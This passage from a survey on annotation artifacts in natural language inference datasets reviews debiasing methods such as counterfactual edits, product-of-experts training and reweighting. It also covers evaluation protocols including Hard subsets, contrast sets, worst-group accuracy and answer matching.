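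Seeing the premise improved RoBERTa's accuracy by only 2.6 and 1.6 points in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples are difficult. That is plausible, because workers had chosen the examples for fooling RoBERTa, and a different model, XLNet, scored only 50.7% and 48.3%. Even so, a test on which the premise helps so little is an odd measure of inference.

Training on ANLI improved some skills more than others. Adding it to the training data raised RoBERTa's score on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Workers had often used numbers to fool the models, in 38% of the first-round examples a linguist analysed and 32% of those from the second round. RoBERTa's scores on tests of negation and word overlap changed by less than a point, and its score on SNLI-Hard rose from 84.5% to 84.7%. Nie and colleagues' own RoBERTa results therefore do not support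 their claim that ANLI is particularly useful for the negation and overlap tests.

### Editing examples to change their labels

Researchers can also edit existing examples and label them again. Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits would remove a correlation between a word and a label. Take a task with two labels, and let *p* be the share of examples with a given word that are positive. Let *s* be the probability that an edit changes the label. If the word survives the edit, its positive share among the edited examples is

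$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s.$$

This share is one half whenever *s* is one half, regardless of *p*. If 80% of the examples were positive and every edit changes the label, the share becomes 20%, so the word now predicts the opposite label just as strongly. If no edit changes the label, the share stays at 80%.

Gardner and colleagues derive the same condition in a more general proof that also covers words added or removed by the edit. The proof assumes that whether an edit changes the label doesn't depend on which words it changes. They admit this is unrealistic for edits made by people. They offer the result as a guideline and advise dataset builders to keep checking the edited data.

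They then examined edits that an earlier project had made to two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an *s* of 0.429, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly associated with an answer. In the IMDb film reviews, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

The reviews probably kept their artifacts because of the kind of words editors changed. Someone who turns a bad review into a good one has to add words such as "great", so those words are still associated with positive reviews after editing. The edits failed to remove artifacts as Gardner and colleagues define them, but there was little to fix on the causal view, since such words help determine whether a review is positive.

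William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman reported in 2020 that models trained on SNLI data with counterfactual edits generalised no better than models trained on unedited data. Gardner and colleagues cite this result and warn that large edited training sets are unlikely to be free of artifacts. Nitish Joshi and He He found in 2022 that such edits can even make other spurious correlations worse.

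More recent work uses language models to edit examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) kept each SNLI hypothesis and used GPT-5 mini to change the premise slightly so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" followed from a premise about two boys on a trampoline, and moving the trampoline inside made the hypothesis a contradiction. Both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to approve the new pair.

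Román Jaimes added the new pairs to the originals, so it helps that the label changes in every pair. Each telltale hypothesis appears once with its old label and once with a new one. The training data had 14,631 original examples with strong cues, their 14,631 edited partners, and an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, redrawn on each pass through the data.

The main measure was consistency, the share of original-and-edited pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. For ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%, but it fell to 84.1% when training left out the ordinary examples.

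This looks better than the 2020 result, but the test is easier. The same pipeline generated the 468 test pairs, so the model may partly have learned how GPT-5 mini edits a caption. Huang and colleagues' negative result was about generalisation, but Román Jaimes reports no results on HANS, SNLI-Hard or any other dataset. The cues also remain informative in the new pairs. "Nobody is" now appears equally often with contradiction and entailment but almost never with neutral, so it still helps a model choose among the three labels.

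The method suits the modest defect view and the causal view because it leaves "nobody" in the data, but what the word implies depends on the premise.

### Product of experts

Researchers can instead leave the data alone and change how the model learns from it. In product-of-experts training, they first train a hypothesis-only model, the "bias model". They then multiply its probabilities by those of the main model, which sees both sentences:

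$$p'_j = \frac{p_j\,b_j}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}$$

Here *p*<sub>j</sub> is the main model's probability for label *j*, *b*<sub>j</sub> is the bias model's, and the denominator makes the combined probabilities add up to one. Wu and colleagues write the same formula as softmax(log *p* + log *b*). Training optimizes the combined prediction *p*′, while testing uses only the main model.

Suppose the bias model is given the hypothesis "Nobody is singing" and assigns 90% to contradiction and 5% to each of the other two labels. A main model that has learned nothing assigns a third to each label, so the combined prediction is also 90% for contradiction. If that is the correct label, the loss (the negative logarithm of its probability) is only 0.11, and the example changes the main model little. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is 3.0, and the example changes the main model a lot. With ordinary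 training, the loss would be 1.10 in both cases. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels are hard to guess from the hypothesis alone.

Mathew (2026) applied a related idea to SNLI in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, with a small effect. The model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, and its accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%. The method gives each training example less weight when the hypothesis-only model is more confident, whether or not that model is right. Despite the paper's title, it does not multiply the two models' probabilities.

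The study is weak evidence even for that method. Mathew reports the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher figure cannot be right for the model used in the comparison, because a main model with 89.1% accuracy would then have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of examples. The lower figure is well below the 61.6% that Román Jaimes got from the same architecture, so the hypothesis-only model probably missed many artifacts. Mathew also labels the comparison of different weighting strengths as simulated.

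### Predicting the premise

Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, turned the task around. They trained a language model to write the premise, given the hypothesis and the label. To classify a pair, they measured how probable the actual premise was under each of the three labels and combined the results with Bayes' rule:

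$$p(y \mid P,H) = \frac{p(P \mid y,H)\,p(y \mid H)}{\sum_{y'} p(P \mid y',H)\,p(y' \mid H)}$$

*P* is the premise, *H* the hypothesis and *y* the label. A hypothesis-only baseline learns *p*(*y* | *H*). Asael and colleagues set this term to one third for every label, so the classifier picks whichever label makes the premise most probable. They prove that when its predictions are averaged over all the premises the model might generate for a hypothesis, each label gets exactly one third, so the hypothesis alone cannot make one label more likely than another.

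The formula represents a reader's default expectation as a single term that can be switched on or off. When a trained hypothesis-only model supplied this term, accuracy was 84.4% on SNLI's test set and 67.2% on SNLI-Hard. When the term gave each label a probability of one third, accuracy was 70.8% and 73.2%. The learned expectation therefore raised accuracy by almost 14 points where the annotators' habits predicted the label and lowered it by six where they did not. Schwartz and Stanovsky are right that defaults help on average, but much of the default learned from SNLI is knowledge of its annotators' habits.

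The table compares these methods with ordinary training. The BERT results are from Wu and colleagues, who took the product-of-experts scores from earlier work. The results for BART, a language model that can process and generate text, are from Asael and colleagues.

| Method | Model | SNLI test | SNLI-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | BERT | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Product of experts | BERT | 90.1% | 82.2% |
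| Original data plus filtered generated data | BERT | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered original data plus filtered generated data | BERT | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary training | BART | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| Predicting the premise | BART | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Predicting the premise, then training to classify | BART | 86.3% | 82.2% |

Predicting the premise removed the gap between the two test sets, but the model did worse than an ordinary one even on the hard examples. It has to learn to write whole captions, although most of their words do not affect the label. In a version of SNLI where people highlighted the words that explain each label, they marked on average fewer than 21% of the words in the premise. Given the hypothesis "the woman is young", the model generated a premise about a woman on a bench for both contradiction and neutral.

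A final round of training to classify repaired much of the damage but let some bias back in. The resulting model matched or beat an ordinary one on the hard part of SNLI, but on the hard part of MultiNLI it scored 76.5%, below the ordinary model's 78.8%. Asael and colleagues nevertheless say that it matches or beats the ordinary model on the hard sets.

Excluding the pure premise-predicting model, the methods gained between 1 and 2.5 points on SNLI-Hard. Product-of-experts training still left an eight-point gap between the full SNLI test set and SNLI-Hard. The premise-predicting model did slightly better on SNLI-Hard than on the full set, which suggests that the hard examples are not inherently harder. Much of the remaining gap is therefore probably due to reliance on the hypothesis.

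### Biases that survive reweighting

Serrano and colleagues tested whether balancing thousands of words at once would remove a model's word biases. They multiplied each training example's loss by a weight, without deleting examples or writing new ones. They chose the weights so that every common word would be as close as possible to equally frequent under each label. For SNLI, they balanced 3,866 words this way.

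They measured the remaining imbalance as the average difference between a word's share of a label and that label's overall share:

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (questions and possible answers) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
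| MultiNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

The method made single words more balanced in three datasets, but it made pairs of words less balanced, and so more predictive of the label, in all three. On MultiNLI, which started with the least imbalance, it made even single words less balanced. The result for pairs is the best empirical support for Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument from combinations, which they had made with toy examples.

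Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the reweighted data. For the words most closely tied to each label, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples where the word appeared with its usual label and examples where it appeared with another. A model without word biases should do equally well on both. On SNLI, if errors fell at random, the probability of a difference as large as the one they observed was still below one in a trillion. Small neural networks with no pretraining showed the same bias, so it could not have come only from pretraining text.

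The tiny probabilities show that a difference exists, but not how large it is. The reweighting also removed less than a third of SNLI's imbalance, so it's unsurprising that some bias remained. QQP is more informative, because its imbalance fell by about 70% and RoBERTa was still clearly biased. On QNLI, the evidence of bias in RoBERTa was mixed before the reweighting and disappeared after it.

Serrano and colleagues also suggest that models learn little from a few heavily weighted examples. Giving more weight to the 13 unusual examples of "nobody" does not make them more varied. Some unusual examples may also be of poor quality. A photo caption rarely shows what someone's "favorite" thing is, so if a hypothesis contains that word and has a label other than neutral, the label may be wrong. If so, part of the difference in accuracy comes from bad labels rather than bias in the model.

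They conclude that changing the existing data may not be enough and that researchers may have to change the models. That is a problem for anyone who wants to get unbiased models by reweighting data. It matters less for the view that artifacts are defects in test sets, because people can write new test examples and nobody has to train on them.

### Balancing and erasing features that affect the label

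Experiments by Joshi and colleagues suggest that the effect of balancing a feature depends on its causal role. The researchers compared word overlap, a necessary feature, meaning that changing it would often change the label, with "!!", an irrelevant feature they added to MultiNLI.

In one experiment, researchers split the training data into two groups by a single feature, such as whether the hypothesis ended in "!!" or how much its words overlapped with the premise. They balanced the labels within each group, then trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. The "!!" made little difference. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data.

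The two overlap groups require different knowledge. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing. "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" because northern Canada is cold. A model trained only on the first kind of inference may fail at the second without having learned any shortcut. Balancing the labels cannot make up for kinds of examples missing from the training data.

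Joshi and colleagues also tried to erase each feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly finding and removing the direction that best predicts the feature. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. Erasing word overlap caused a large drop on pairs with high overlap and no entailment, the pairs that a model relying on overlap gets wrong. A model has to detect that the words match before it can detect that their order differs.

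Balancing the data and product-of-experts training, which are less drastic methods, left overlap at least as easy to read from the model's representation as before. This had surprised some researchers, who expected a debiased model to stop representing the feature. On the causal view it should happen, because a model has to represent "not" to understand "not good". Balancing did make "!!" much harder to read, but product-of-experts training made it only slightly harder.

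These results count against the strong defect view as a guide to training, since making a necessary feature uninformative doesn't teach a model how to use it. They also count against accepting every regularity, because RoBERTa did no worse when it could no longer detect "!!". For word overlap and negation, Joshi and colleagues think the main difficulty is that models are trained on too few of the rarer combinations, such as the different ways of using a negation. They expect large language models to help, because those models have already been trained on many such constructions and can attempt a task without further training on a large, biased dataset.

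## How to evaluate models if artifacts are defects

Because the defect view is strongest for test data, it leads mainly to rules for building tests and reporting scores.

### Baselines for the dataset

Anyone who releases an NLI dataset should publish a hypothesis-only score and a majority baseline with it. Evaluators should compare a full-input model with the hypothesis-only score rather than with chance, as Potts recommends. If the hypothesis-only score is 67% and the full-input model scores 90%, the full-input model makes about 70% fewer errors.

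The baseline should come from a trained classifier, because prompting can miss regularities that training would find. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge. The small language model Qwen3-4B picked the right option 23% of the time when prompted, and 41% after being trained on the options of other questions. The 41% is a lower bound, since a better classifier might score higher.

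The baseline cannot prove that a dataset is clean or that full-input models take the shortcut, so the protocol needs other tests as well.

The *z*-test of Gardner and colleagues adds a list of the words that predict a label. On a test set, the list will usually be short because words that only weakly predict a label rarely occur often enough to pass the test. A word that goes with the neutral label 40% of the time instead of a third would have to appear in about 1,200 hypotheses, or 12% of a test set of 10,000, to pass the threshold of 4.96 that they used for SNLI. A word that goes with it 60% of the time needs only about 80 occurrences. It is better to find these words in the much larger training set, and then report how often, in the test set, each one occurs with the label it predicts.

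### Hard and Easy subsets

For MultiNLI as well as SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues separated the "Hard" pairs, which fastText got wrong without the premise, from the remaining "Easy" ones. They then tested three leading models of the time, all trained on the original data:

| Model | SNLI full | SNLI Hard | SNLI Easy | MultiNLI matched full | MultiNLI matched Hard | MultiNLI matched Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
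| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 85.3% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% | 74.1% | 59.3% | 86.2% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% | 77.0% | 64.1% | 87.6% |

The full score is an average of the other two, weighted by the size of each subset. If *h* is the share of Hard items in SNLI, DIIN's scores give

$$72.7h + 93.4(1-h) = 86.5, \qquad h = \frac{93.4-86.5}{93.4-72.7} = \frac{6.9}{20.7} \approx 0.33.$$

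About a third of the items are therefore Hard, which matches fastText's error rate of 33%. That third contains two-thirds of DIIN's errors.

A model that copied fastText's answers would score 100% on Easy and zero on Hard. Hard contains only items on which the usual cues mislead, so the Hard score doesn't estimate accuracy on unbiased data. To estimate that, one can reweight the subsets so that fastText would be right only a third of the time. DIIN then scores 93.4/3 + 2 × 72.7/3, or 79.6%, about seven points below its published score. This assumes that the two subsets differ only in how well the hypothesis predicts the label.

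The main objection is that "hard" means hard for one classifier. Poliak and colleagues' neural encoder reached 69% on SNLI, so it would have produced a slightly smaller Hard subset with different examples. The subset can also contain new artifacts, such as a link between "no" and labels other than contradiction. A model that learned this reversed link would do well on Hard by relying on an artifact.

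But such a model would do badly on Easy, so publishing both scores would expose it. Evaluators can also define Hard with several classifiers at once and check whether the ranking of models changes.

### Tests built against a model

Filtering with a full-input model is riskier. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the AFLite filter to the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two tests of commonsense reasoning. They used one model, the adversary, to turn each example into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on those numbers. They discarded the examples that most of the classifiers labelled correctly, then repeated the process. They did this with each of 18 models as the adversary and tested all 18 on each filtered set.

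Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. On the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models depended heavily on which adversary filtered the set, partly because the models' scores were so close together that a few items could change the order. Models did especially badly when they shared a pretrained base with the adversary. The filter kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputable labels.

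Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, doubt that tests built this way measure the intended ability. Filtering can remove every example of a skill the adversary has, even if the task requires that skill. It also favors models whose errors differ from the adversary's. Suppose the adversary is wrong on 10% of items and the test consists only of those. A new model with the same overall error rate, but whose errors are independent of the adversary's, would score about 90% on the filtered test, while the adversary would score zero.

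A defender of the Hard subset can reply that fastText classifies each pair without the premise, so no pair is discarded because fastText compared the two sentences correctly. This answers much of the objection to full-input filters, though the Hard subset may still contain a disproportionate share of wrong labels.

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a benchmark instead. A high score should imply robust performance on the task, the labels should be accurate and unambiguous, the test should detect meaningful differences between models, and it should not reward harmful social biases. The first criterion limits artifacts, but less strictly than the competency condition. It requires only that no system can score close to humans without the relevant language skills, so a few words that appear more often with one label would be acceptable.

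Under Bowman and Dahl's second criterion, annotators would recheck the Hard items. Some disagreements have no right answer, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". They cite a finding that 20% of examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous.

Bowman and Dahl's criterion about detecting differences matters because dividing a test into subsets makes each score less certain. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 81% takes a few thousand examples. Going from 80% to 81% and going from 98% to 98.1% both remove a twentieth of the errors, but Bowman and Dahl say the second improvement takes about a hundred times as much data to detect. The standard formula gives a factor of about twelve, because the number of examples needed is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the accuracy and *d* the difference.

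### Different biases in training and test data

Tan and colleagues recommend that training and test sets have different biases, so that models don't get credit for correlations the two sets share. They tried to do this by pruning SNLI's training set and leaving the test set unchanged. They used a Naive Bayes classifier to score how easily each example's label could be predicted from two-word sequences in the hypothesis. They removed the easiest example, updated the classifier, and repeated the process until they had removed a fifth of the data.

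| Training data | Hypothesis-only model | Full-input model (ESIM) |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 64% | 88% |
| A random fifth removed | 59% | 87% |
| The most predictable fifth removed | 56% | 85% |

Targeted pruning lowered ESIM's score by two points more than random pruning did. A hypothesis-only model still scored 56% on the pruned data, so this small difference doesn't establish that ESIM relied little on the artifacts. The training and test sets still shared most of their bias, which makes the experiment a weak version of the test that Tan and colleagues recommend.

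A stronger version could overcorrect. If most test hypotheses with "nobody" were entailed, a model trained on SNLI would do worse on them than one that had never seen the word's usual label. The score would then depend on how much the designer had skewed the labels. Under the defect view, the test set only needs "nobody" to be equally common with each label, so that the correlation neither helps nor hurts.

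### Challenge sets and unfamiliar grammar

A challenge set tests for one suspected shortcut, using examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. A low score shows that a model fails on those examples, but not always that the shortcut caused the failures. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this with two tests of word overlap, HANS and a set of ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise.

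| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MultiNLI, entailed | MultiNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On HANS, RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on overlap, since it scores 44 points higher when overlap gives the right answer, but on MultiNLI the difference is under four points. Joshi and colleagues explain that HANS also requires a model to understand constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers" or the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model could fail on these because it was trained on few examples of them.

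Neither score isolates the effect of word overlap, though, and the MultiNLI result may overstate how well models perform. A hypothesis can share more than 80% of its words with the premise and still add a "not", so a model could use the negation artifact to avoid being misled by the overlap artifact.

A defender of the defect view can fairly reply that a competent reader understands the passive, so a wrong answer on HANS is still a failure of inference. That justifies keeping HANS in the protocol, but as a measure of how well a model handles particular constructions. To support a claim about overlap, evaluators should report HANS results alongside results on a set with similar overlap and familiar grammar.

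### Contrast sets and consistency

A contrast set tests whether a model notices small changes that matter. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts slightly edit examples from existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. The edits are small so that they keep any artifacts in the original. The consistency score works like Román Jaimes's, except that a model must be right on the original and every edited version.

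The team did this for ten datasets, none of them for NLI, and estimated that about a week of one person's work yields 1,000 examples for many of them. For four datasets, they also tested themselves, making sure that nobody answered their own edits:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
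| PERSPECTRUM (is a statement for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (tracking who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models' scores fell more than people's on every dataset, so the edits did more than make the examples harder. On Quoref, however, people also lost nearly seven points, which could account for part of the model's fifteen-point drop.

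For NLI, the most useful edit changes the premise and keeps the hypothesis the same, as Srikanth and Rudinger did. A model that ignores the premise must give both versions the same answer, so it can be right on at most one, and its consistency is zero. This is true of every hypothesis-only model, whereas membership of the Hard subset depends on the choice of classifier.

Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because a more accurate model will get more pairs right by chance. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, calculate how much. Suppose a test has *n* pairs and a model gets *a* of the 2*n* answers right. If the right answers were scattered at random, the probability that exactly *c* pairs would be fully correct is

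$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The numerator is the number of ways to choose the *c* fully correct pairs, the pairs with one right answer, and which answer is right in each of these. The denominator is the number of ways to place *a* right answers. Adding up these probabilities for every value of *c* up to the model's own gives its relative consistency, the chance that an equally accurate model would get no more pairs fully correct.

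With 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45 consistent pairs has a relative consistency of 93%. A model with 75% accuracy and 55 consistent pairs scores higher on both raw measures, but its relative consistency is only 37%. If their correct answers were scattered at random, the two models would have about 42 and 56 consistent pairs, so the first is more consistent than chance and the second slightly less.

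Johnson and Marasović also applied the measure to a grammatical parser that Gardner and colleagues had tested on attaching prepositional phrases to verbs or nouns. The parser was right 55.3% of the time, which would give a consistency of about 31% by chance. Its actual consistency was 17.3%, so its relative consistency was near zero. We would expect this result from a parser that always chooses the same attachment for words such as "demanded talks with" and ignores the rest of the phrase.

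A high relative consistency is weaker evidence because the formula assumes that all examples are equally difficult. If one version of an example is easy, the other tends to be easy too, which produces consistent pairs even if the model has no special grasp of what changed.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". They can show that a model fails near a given example, but a perfect score doesn't show that the model would handle edits nobody tried. The researchers advise dataset authors to list the relevant language phenomena in advance and to write the edits without checking each one against a model, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks.

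### Worst-group accuracy

An average can hide a group of examples on which a shortcut fails. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on whichever group it handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy}(g).$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) divides MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". BERT's accuracy averaged 82.5% but was 65.7% on its worst group.

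Harder inferences in some groups could explain part of this gap. To see how much training could change it, Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to minimise its loss on the worst group, and stopped early so that it would not memorise the training data. This model reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group and 81.4% on average, compared with 66.0% and 82.8% for ordinary training that also stopped early. The test examples were the same, so their difficulty alone does not explain the 66.0%.

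The smallest group, entailed hypotheses with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore enlarged the test set to 30% of the data. That gives this group about 900 test examples and a margin of error of about three points at 66% accuracy. MultiNLI's public development set, which holds 5% of the data, would have given it about 150 examples and a margin of nearly eight points.

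The measure covers only the groups that someone thought to define. A model could do equally well on all six and still rely on "sleeping" or sentence length. Adding more groups would cover more shortcuts, but each group would be smaller and its score noisier, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be low by chance. Evaluators should therefore choose a few groups before testing and publish each group's size.

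### Repairing multiple-choice tests

The defect view also applies to the multiple-choice tests now common for language models, where the answer options play the role of the hypothesis. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question:

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% |
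| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (choosing a continuation) | 25% | 93% |

One remedy is answer matching, in which the model answers the question in its own words without seeing any options, so it can't use shortcuts based on them. A second model then judges whether the response means the same as a reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues tested whether the second model can be trusted by comparing its verdicts with reliable grades. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On mathematics problems, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while multiple-choice scoring of the same problems scored 0.26. A much larger model that judged responses without a reference answer scored 0.72. On natural-language questions, the best matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the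 graders agreed with each other.

Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by more than 20 points under answer matching, and the best model tested scored 60%. Shortcuts can explain only part of the drop, because a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 70%. Guessing therefore explains about ten points, and using knowledge to rule out wrong options may explain some more. The ranking of models also changed, which could affect which model people choose based on these tests.

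Answer matching needs questions that have one correct answer and make sense without the options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions because they did not meet these conditions, and the remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics. They also did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving a vague response or several answers at once. The method does not work for NLI, because the three possible answers are always the same and the clue is in the hypothesis, which the model has to see.

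Another remedy is to keep the format and remove the items whose surface features most reveal the answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which pairs a true answer with a common misconception. They measured six such features of each answer, including length, negations and hedging words. A simple classifier using only these features identified the true answer 68.9% of the time.

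Their cleaning method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair *i* a score for how much it reinforces the pattern:

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here Δ*z*<sub>i,f</sub> is the difference between the true and false answers on feature *f*, the barred term is the average difference across the dataset, and *β*<sub>f</sub> is the weight the classifier gives the feature. The last term is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average and 0 otherwise. The method removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and repeats until the features reveal almost nothing about which answer is true. It then restores any pair it can without exceeding the limit.

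476 of the 790 pairs remained, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%. The ranking of 14 models stayed close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.915, while random subsets of the same size averaged 0.96.

Checking six features cannot show that a test is free of artifacts. The same six separate the labels in SNLI only weakly, yet fastText labels two-thirds of that dataset correctly using only the words of the hypothesis. Some of the removed pairs may also have been sound. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so a true answer often has to deny something. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation can be appropriate there, but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much through its wording.

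Repairs can also introduce new faults. Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag but 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of it. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model to MMLU questions. In their BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found that the share of questions with a supposedly wrong option that was actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one case, the right answer was "zero" and an added option, meant to be wrong, was "does not change", which is equivalent. Anyone who treats artifacts as defects therefore has to repeat the checks after every repair.

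### A specimen report

The table below shows what a report on two NLI models might look like. All the figures are invented. The test set has 10,000 pairs, a majority baseline of 34% and a hypothesis-only baseline of 67%. The human scores come from trained annotators.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 89.4% | 89.0% | 94% |
| Easy subset (6,700 pairs) | 96% | 92% | 95% |
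| Hard subset (3,300 pairs) | 76% | 83% | 92% |
| Worst of six groups (at least 400 pairs each) | 68% | 79% | 90% |
| Edited premises (500 pairs) | 69% | 83% | 92% |
| Consistency on originals and edits | 60% | 76% | 88% |
| Challenge set for word overlap, not entailed | 55% | 58% | 95% |
| Ordinary pairs with high overlap, not entailed | 91% | 92% | 95% |

Model A would rank first on a conventional leaderboard, but its 0.4-point lead is about the size of the sampling error. Model B leads by seven points on the Hard subset, several times more than chance would explain. If we reweight the subsets so that the hypothesis-only classifier would be right a third of the time, A scores 82.7% and B scores 86.0%.

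These results would support the claim that B relies less than A on cues in the hypothesis. The edited premises are the best evidence, because they do not depend on fastText or a list of negation words. When the premise changes and the hypothesis stays the same, A loses about 20 points, B loses six, and people lose two.

Both models also have trouble with the constructions in the challenge set. They do well on ordinary pairs with high word overlap, so their errors on the challenge set don't show that they generally answer "entailment" when words overlap.

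The report would not justify the claim that B understands inference, because B could still use a shortcut that nobody tested. It would also be inadequate under the strict form of the defect view, because the test set itself fails as long as single words predict its labels. An evaluator who accepts the modest form could still publish the comparison between A and B, using the 83% on the Hard subset rather than the 89% on the full test as the main evidence of B's ability.

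## How to evaluate models if the regularities are natural

If competent readers rely on default expectations, a test on which those expectations mostly fail is a poor measure of how well a model reads. The Hard score leaves out the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier guesses correctly, and examples like these may make up most of a model's input in practice. Evaluation under the natural-property view therefore requires tests that keep the regularities but still show whether a model uses the premise.

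No single paper sets out the whole protocol. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose three parts of it: data with richer contexts, models that can decline to answer, and testing with few or no training examples. For separate reasons, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), propose scoring models against the full spread of human answers. The view's assumptions also imply three parts that Schwartz and Stanovsky do not propose: drawing test items from the setting of use, measuring what the premise adds, and correcting for changes in how often each label occurs.

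### Test items from the setting of use

A default helps only where it holds, so the test data has to come from the setting where people will use the model. Suppose a newspaper wants a system that checks whether its archive supports a claim. The test items should be real claims submitted by its reporters, paired with the passages its search engine retrieved. If the passages contradict most claims containing "nobody", the test should keep that pattern, because it will also help the system in daily use.

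This rule does not justify using the ordinary SNLI score. SNLI's training and test sets have the same regularities, but these come largely from three requests made to crowd workers, and no user of a model makes those requests. An in-distribution test is natural in the relevant sense only if both sets come from the setting where the model will be used.

Accuracy can mislead even on a natural sample. If 85% of the retrieved passages neither support nor contradict the claim, a system that always answers "neutral" is right 85% of the time without reading anything. Evaluators also need to measure how much the model gains from reading the premise.

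### Measuring what the premise adds

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much a given kind of model can learn about the label from an input. Let 𝒱 be a family of models, such as every version of BERT that fine-tuning could produce. The family's remaining uncertainty about the label, given an input *X*, is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(\text{label} \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](\text{label})\big].$$

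Here *f*[*X*](label) is the probability that model *f* assigns to the correct label, and the infimum is taken over all models in the family to find the best one. In practice, researchers fine-tune a model on *X* and average its loss on unseen examples. The usable information in *X* is how much lower the uncertainty is with *X* than for a model given an empty input.

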